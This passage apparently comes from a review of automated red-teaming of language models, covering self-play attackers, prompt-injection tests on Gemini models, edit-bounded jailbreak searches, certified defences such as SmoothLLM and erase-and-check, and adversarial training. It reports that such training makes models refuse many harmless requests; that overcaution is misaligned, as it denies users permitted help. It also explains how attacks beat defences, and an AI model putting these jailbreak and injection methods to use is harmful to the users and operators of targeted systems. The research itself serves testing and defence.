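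Later versions of the attacker did better against almost every version of the defender. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against one fixed defender, it became good at beating that defender but did worse against others. Self-play against a single defender also often led to one narrow kind of attack. Using many defenders helped because the attacker had to find each one's vulnerabilities. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight.

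Some rewarded attacks exposed no real weakness. The attackers often exploited ambiguous rules, where an innocent reply could trigger the automatic check. For example, if a shop prohibited its model from mentioning certain brands, and one of them shared its name with a bird, an attacker trained against that rule would probably ask many questions about birds.

In controlled experiments, defenders that trained against an attacker trained by self-play became robust faster, and ended up more robust, than defenders that trained against an untrained attacker, even one that could test its attacks first. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of one especially hard set of attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In a repeat of the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6.

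Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 can't isolate the effect of training against GPT-Red, because the two models differ in other ways and OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. The low attack success rate against GPT-5.6 may also be partly due to its training against the same attacker. Wallace and colleagues partly address this by holding back the strongest attacks and some entire task types from training. On these, average resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, which is much better than before but still leaves many failures.

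OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests. If so, a near-perfect score on such a test may mean only that its attacks are too weak for current models.

### Gemini 4 Argon as attacker and target

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in November 2026 that the strength of the attacker can change how robust a target is judged to be. They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools for a user, and the attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool. They chose harmless unwanted actions so that a target couldn't resist just by recognising danger. A program checks whether the tool call almost exactly matches the one the attacker wanted, which avoids most of the doubts about model-based judges.

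Sixteen copies of the attacking model worked on each scenario in eight teams, sharing notes and their best attempts. Each copy could make up to 20 queries. The table shows the proportion of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded within the first 150 queries.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
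| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

The differences among the three Flash attackers are mostly too small to matter with 100 scenarios, but Argon is clearly stronger. Replacing 3.8 Flash with Argon as the attacker multiplied the odds of success by about five against both targets, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. This is consistent with the capability-gap curve, which predicts an equal change in the odds for both targets if its slope is the same for each, but two targets are too few to confirm the curve for prompt injection.

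The capability gap explains differences between targets much less well. When a model attacks a copy of itself, the gap is zero on any benchmark, yet the success rates were 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash do well on general benchmarks but failed to resist attacks in over 90% of scenarios against every attacker in the table. A high benchmark score therefore does not reliably indicate that a model will resist attacks.

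Argon's success rate against itself rose from 13% after 150 queries to 34% after all 320. If each query had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have risen to only about 26%. The difference suggests that the agents learned from earlier queries, which is consistent with the advantage of sequential queries in the GPT-Red experiments, though chance could explain part of it.

Experience from other scenarios also helped. Against 3.8 Flash, an attacker using the same model succeeded in 9% of scenarios without a store of earlier successes and 27% with one. The store made almost no difference to Argon, which went from 65% to 66%. When Argon started with an empty store and added its own successes during the test, it reached 95%. A test that starts afresh with each scenario can therefore greatly underestimate the success rate of an attacker that keeps its earlier successes.

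Kurakin and colleagues think that skill at prompt injection goes together with skill in other areas of cybersecurity. In a second comparison, which included three openly available models as attackers, Argon scored 87% on a benchmark of software exploitation, while GLM-5.3 came second with 54%. Argon's attacks also succeeded most often. This is weak support for a specific link, because there were only five attackers and one was far ahead of the rest, and general ability would explain the result equally well. Small differences between attackers also deserve little weight, since 3.8 Flash succeeded against 3.6 Flash 89% of the time in the first comparison and 83% in the second.

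The high success rates in the table depend on the attacks having harmless goals and on Google having switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. A smaller test kept those defences on and used scenarios from an older benchmark. In that test, the same kind of attack, run by GLM-5.3, succeeded against 3.6 Flash within 25 queries in 6 of 80 cases.

### Capability without a limit on edit size

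None of these three studies holds edit size fixed. Panfilov and colleagues let the attacker write a new prompt around the request. Wallace and colleagues restrict where the attack may appear and sometimes its length, which limits how much text the attacker can insert but not how far that text can be from a seed prompt. Kurakin and colleagues give their agents a starting text but let them replace it completely.

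A more capable attacker may succeed because it finds better small edits or because it makes better use of the freedom to write a different prompt. If much of its advantage comes from persuasion, a strict limit on edit size could remove most of that advantage, since changing two words of "Which of your kettles boils fastest?" leaves little room to persuade. But a strict limit could also increase the advantage, because working edits are rarer close to the seed prompt, and a capable model that learns from each reply may find them where a weak one has to rely on luck.

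The tester would need to plot success against edit size separately for each attacker, using the same seeds, target, judge and number of queries. If strong and weak attackers had similar success rates with small edits, capability would matter mainly when the attacker is allowed large edits. If their success rates still differed, a weak attacker's failure with small edits would be little evidence about the target. Without these curves, nobody can use the 31% figure for equally capable models to predict how often an attacker will succeed with small edits.

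## Using bounded edits to test and defend models

A tester can use a single attacker to compare topics without knowing how strong the attacker is. If the attacker breaks the shop's chatbot far more often on questions about comparisons than on questions about returns, with the same budget, the developer knows to examine comparisons first. Edit size also matters for defence, because some defences come with a proof that they work against edits up to a stated size.

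### Mapping weak topics

Nöther and colleagues compared Vicuna 7B's failures across topics, using seed prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts sorted by type of harm. They altered the seed prompts with DART at $\epsilon=0.5$ and grouped the results into four areas: violence, controversial and adult topics, illegal and dangerous instructions, and privacy.

Vicuna failed most noticeably on controversial and adult topics, where the altered prompts drew slurs, insults and sexually explicit text. It resisted the attacks well on self-harm, terrorism and organised crime, and privacy. DART also rarely succeeded with prompts about violence or with most requests for illegal and dangerous instructions, though it succeeded more often with those about non-violent unethical behaviour.

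The judge may explain much of this pattern, since a toxicity classifier can miss a polite reply that reveals private information. In one printed example, a user asks for an actor's home address, and the small GPT-2 target appears to supply one without any edit to the prompt. The reply clearly violates privacy but contains no offensive language. The audit is therefore good evidence that small edits can make Vicuna use offensive language, but weak evidence that Vicuna protects private information. A tester who wants to compare topics needs a judge that works on all of them, or a separate judge for each.

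The same $\epsilon$ doesn't guarantee equally large edits on every topic, because vec2text may garble some topics more than others. Reporting each topic's average similarity next to its success rate would show whether this had happened.

### What a failed search leaves open

Suppose the attacker fails on all 50 of the shop's questions about returns. The tester still can't rule out a true success rate of 6% on such questions, because an attacker with that rate would fail on all 50 about 5% of the time. Testing more questions would narrow the range of plausible rates, but only for this attacker.

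DART tries only one altered prompt per seed, so a low failure rate on a topic shows only that this attacker rarely succeeded there. A better attacker might find failures near the same 50 questions, because even a short question can be edited in many ways. For example, "Which of your kettles boils fastest?" has six words. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 180,000 ways to replace one of them and 13.5 billion ways to replace two.

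A failed search for adversarial prompts can make a model look more robust than it is. Lüdke and colleagues found that the MixAT version of Llama 3 8B resisted five other attacks almost completely, but not prompts sampled from a diffusion model. That attack had no limit on edit size, but a search restricted to limited edits could mislead in the same way.

### Voting over altered copies

To rule out attacks that nobody has tried, a defender needs a proof, which requires assumptions about the attack. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) study jailbreaks that append a suffix, a string of characters chosen to make the target comply. They found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 to below 1%, depending on the kind of change.

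They call a suffix $S$ *k*-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters have changed:

$$J(G,S')=0\iff d_H(S,S')\ge k$$

Here $G$ is the request, $S'$ is a changed suffix of the same length, $d_H$ is the Hamming distance, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds a failure and 0 otherwise.

SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of each incoming prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy. It alters the whole prompt because it doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where one begins. The target answers every copy, and a judge checks the replies. If more than half are failures, the program returns one of the failures. Otherwise it returns one of the acceptable replies. If each copy has an independent chance $\alpha$ of defusing the attack, the chance of an acceptable reply is

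$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Take a prompt of 50 characters, 20 of them in a 2-unstable suffix, and replace five characters at random in each copy. A copy defuses the attack if at least two of the five replacements fall in the suffix. The chance that none do is $\binom{30}{5}/\binom{50}{5}$, or 0.067, and the chance that exactly one does is $20\binom{30}{4}/\binom{50}{5}$, or 0.259. That leaves $\alpha=0.674$. With five copies, the chance that at least three are safe is

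$$10\alpha^3(1-\alpha)^2+5\alpha^4(1-\alpha)+\alpha^5\approx0.80$$

Eleven copies raise it to 0.89. (This assumes that every replacement differs from the original character.)

The result depends heavily on $k$, which the defender doesn't know. If the suffix were 3-unstable, $\alpha$ would drop to 0.31 and the chance of an acceptable reply with five copies to 0.18. Adding copies would then lower that chance further, because most copies would produce the harmful reply and the majority determines the output.

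Changing more characters would raise $\alpha$ again, but it would also damage ordinary questions. A 10% change replaces three of the 36 characters in the question about the fastest kettle. Robey and colleagues report a small but "non-negligible" loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The target also has to produce $N$ replies instead of one.

The definition is also too strict for real suffixes, which may survive some changes of $k$ characters and fail after others, depending on which characters change. Robey and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces it with a probabilistic version.

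### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a procedure that requires no assumption about how fragile an attack is. It uses a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The procedure erases up to $d$ tokens from an incoming prompt in every permitted way, then runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure labels the original prompt harmful.

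Suppose the shop's filter for requests about rivals flags "Name a better kettle brand". An attacker adds three words to the end to get past the filter. If each word is one token and $d=3$, the procedure also checks the prompt without its last one, two and three words. The shortest version is the original request, which the filter flags, so the attack fails whatever the three words were.

The procedure certifies only that if the filter flags a prompt, erase-and-check will also flag that prompt with up to $d$ added tokens. A fourth word would put the shop's prompt outside the guarantee. The defender can choose a larger $d$, but this requires more checks, and how many more depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table shows the number of versions to check for a 30-token prompt, including the prompt itself.

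| Where the added tokens may be | $d=3$ | $d=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 88 | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4,526 | about 1.05 billion |

For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure with Llama 2 as the filter certifiably detected 92% of harmful prompts and correctly labelled 97% of safe ones. With a small classifier trained for the task, the figures were 100% and 98%. The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts without any additions, so measuring it doesn't require running an attack. The classifier was trained on examples from the same collection as the test prompts, so it could be less accurate on other kinds of harmful request.

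Mislabelling 3% of safe prompts would be a problem for a shop. If it received 10,000 messages and ten were attacks, the Llama 2 version would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 300 ordinary questions. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts, but these do not provide the guarantee.

### Fluent rewrites

Neither guarantee covers a fluent rewrite of the whole prompt. If the attacker turns "Name a better kettle brand" into "Whose kettles would you buy if you didn't work here?", erasing words cannot recover the original. Erasing also cannot recover the original if the attacker replaces a single word, and the certificate covers only additions.

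SmoothLLM's proof assumes that the attack uses a separate suffix that stops working after a few character changes. A fluent question works through its meaning, which usually survives a few typos. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM also reduced the success of PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, but this is an experimental result for one attack.

Erase-and-check also has a gap when tests use harmless seeds. The filter shouldn't flag a question about the fastest kettle, so the certificate doesn't apply to any altered version of it, even one that makes the chatbot name a rival. DART searches for this kind of failure.

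Kumar and colleagues also question whether real attackers would keep their edits small. An attack on an image classifier may need to escape human notice, but someone trying to get a harmful answer from a chatbot doesn't care how odd the prompt looks. This is a strong objection to using an edit budget to model malicious users, but a weaker one when the tester wants to know what ordinary customers might run into, or on which topics the model is weak.

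Perplexity filters work well against suffixes that look like gibberish and less well against fluent text. The prompts that Lüdke and colleagues sampled from a diffusion model have perplexity similar to that of ordinary prompts, so a threshold low enough to block most of them would also block many customers' prompts. The odder prompts from Al-Lawati and colleagues' diffusion model were easier to filter.

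A different kind of guarantee could cover fluent prompts by bounding how often an attacker succeeds instead of how much it edits. Lüdke and colleagues suggest that their analysis might one day support such guarantees. For example, if 2,000 independent samples from an attacker all failed on a request, the tester could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of that attacker's prompts would succeed on that request, though this bound would not apply to any other attacker.

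### Training on generated prompts

Developers can also train a target model on the prompts that break it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), three of whom had worked on the original diffusion attack, do this with prompts from a diffusion model in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They argue that earlier adversarial training protects a model around a small, fixed set of prompts but leaves it open to natural variations, such as the same request in the past tense.

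Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), starts with harmful replies to 100 requests. The diffusion model LLaDA writes 1,000 prompts for each reply. The researchers send these to the target, score its answers and keep the 16 most effective prompts per request, 1,600 in all. They then train the target to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log M(y\mid x+\delta)-\log M(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda L_{KL}$$

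where $y$ is the harmful reply, $x$ is a prompt from the diffusion model $p$, $M$ is the target and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a refusal. The vector $\delta$ shifts the embeddings of the prompt's tokens in the direction that makes the harmful reply more likely and the refusal less likely. Training then pushes the other way. $L_{KL}$ penalises changes in the target's behaviour on ordinary conversations, with weight $\lambda$.

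The inner maximisation is itself an attack by small edits, but on embeddings instead of words. Hu and colleagues set no effective limit on the length of $\delta$. They control its strength by the number of steps the program takes, which is 20 for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen 2.5 14B.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss always lies between $-M_0$ and $M_0$, the average loss on the diffusion model's prompts differs from the average on real prompts for the same harmful replies by at most $2M_0\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts. The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, its maximum, the bound adds no information, because two numbers in that range can't differ by more than $2M_0$ anyway. They don't estimate $\varepsilon$, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

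The trained models were tested on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, counting plain repetition of the request as an attack. The last column shows results on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. CAT uses the same kind of training with embedding shifts, but without the diffusion model's prompts.

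| Target and training | GCG | PAIR | Random character changes | Diffusion sampling | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, standard | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |
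| Qwen 2.5 14B, standard | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 39% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46% |

DAT greatly improved resistance to attacks absent from its training. On Llama 3, the success rate fell from 39% to 8% for GCG, from 30% to 8% for PAIR, and from 99% to zero for random character changes. But the older defences did about as well against these three attacks. DAT's lead in the "any attack" column, where its success rate was 36% against 77% for the next best defence, comes almost entirely from diffusion sampling, the method that supplied its training prompts. The test requests came from a different collection, so the target had not simply memorised the prompts, but the results are still weaker evidence of general robustness than they first appear.

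Training Llama 3 on the diffusion model's prompts without the embedding shifts left it almost as vulnerable to random character changes as before, at 88%. Learning to refuse many fluent versions of a request evidently doesn't teach a model to refuse a garbled one, so the two parts of the method protect against different attacks.

The main drawback is needless refusals. On XSTest, the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 66% to 46% for Llama 3 and from 75% to 46% for Qwen. A shop's chatbot with the same problem might refuse to say whether a kettle has a "kill switch". The diffusion prompts don't seem to be the cause on Llama 3, because CAT and MixAT led to about the same loss. General knowledge scores hardly changed on Llama 3, but Qwen lost between 1.6 and 4.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Developers can choose gentler settings, and Hu and colleagues report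 that a model trained this way with DAT was nearly as helpful as the original and still resisted diffusion sampling about as well as models trained with earlier methods at their usual settings.

Both the number and the effectiveness of the training prompts mattered a lot. Diffusion sampling still broke Llama 3 on 54% of requests after training with one prompt per request, and on 22% after training with 16. In another comparison at equal helpfulness, the model resisted attacks on 78% of requests after training on the 16 most effective prompts and on 39% after training on the 16 least effective. Prompts that break the target are therefore much more useful for training than a large collection of failed attempts.

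This suggests that the failures a tester finds near real customer questions could be good training material. This is still a guess, because Nöther and colleagues did not train any target on the prompts DART found, and a model trained on small edits might stay weak against larger ones. Wallace and colleagues also made their defenders more robust by training them on generated attacks, but they still describe robustness as "far from solved".

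### Which diffusion models to release

Diffusion models that can work backwards from a harmful reply to a prompt help attackers as well as defenders. Lüdke and colleagues want developers to test for this ability before releasing a model. They suggest that developers could then publish only the instruction-tuned versions, which were weak attackers, or suppress the ability in some other way.

However, anyone with the weights could train the model further, which might restore the ability that instruction tuning may have removed. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Lüdke and colleagues say only that the tuning "appears to remove" the ability, so it may only have been weakened, which would probably make it easier to restore. They also cite later work by Limbach and colleagues in which further training made a diffusion model a better attacker, but that work does not show that training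 can restore the ability after instruction tuning.

Several capable base models are already public, including the ones used in these attacks, so the proposal could limit access only to future, stronger models. It would also hinder defenders, since Hu and colleagues built their training set with a public base model. Developers could reduce this problem by giving selected researchers access to unreleased base models, though this might leave out smaller groups.

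Lüdke and colleagues similarly contacted providers of public AI assistants before releasing their code, and withheld the generated prompts. They argue that secrecy would offer little protection because the method is easy to reproduce once someone knows the idea. If they are right, withholding base models probably does more to allow time for better defences than to prevent the attack.
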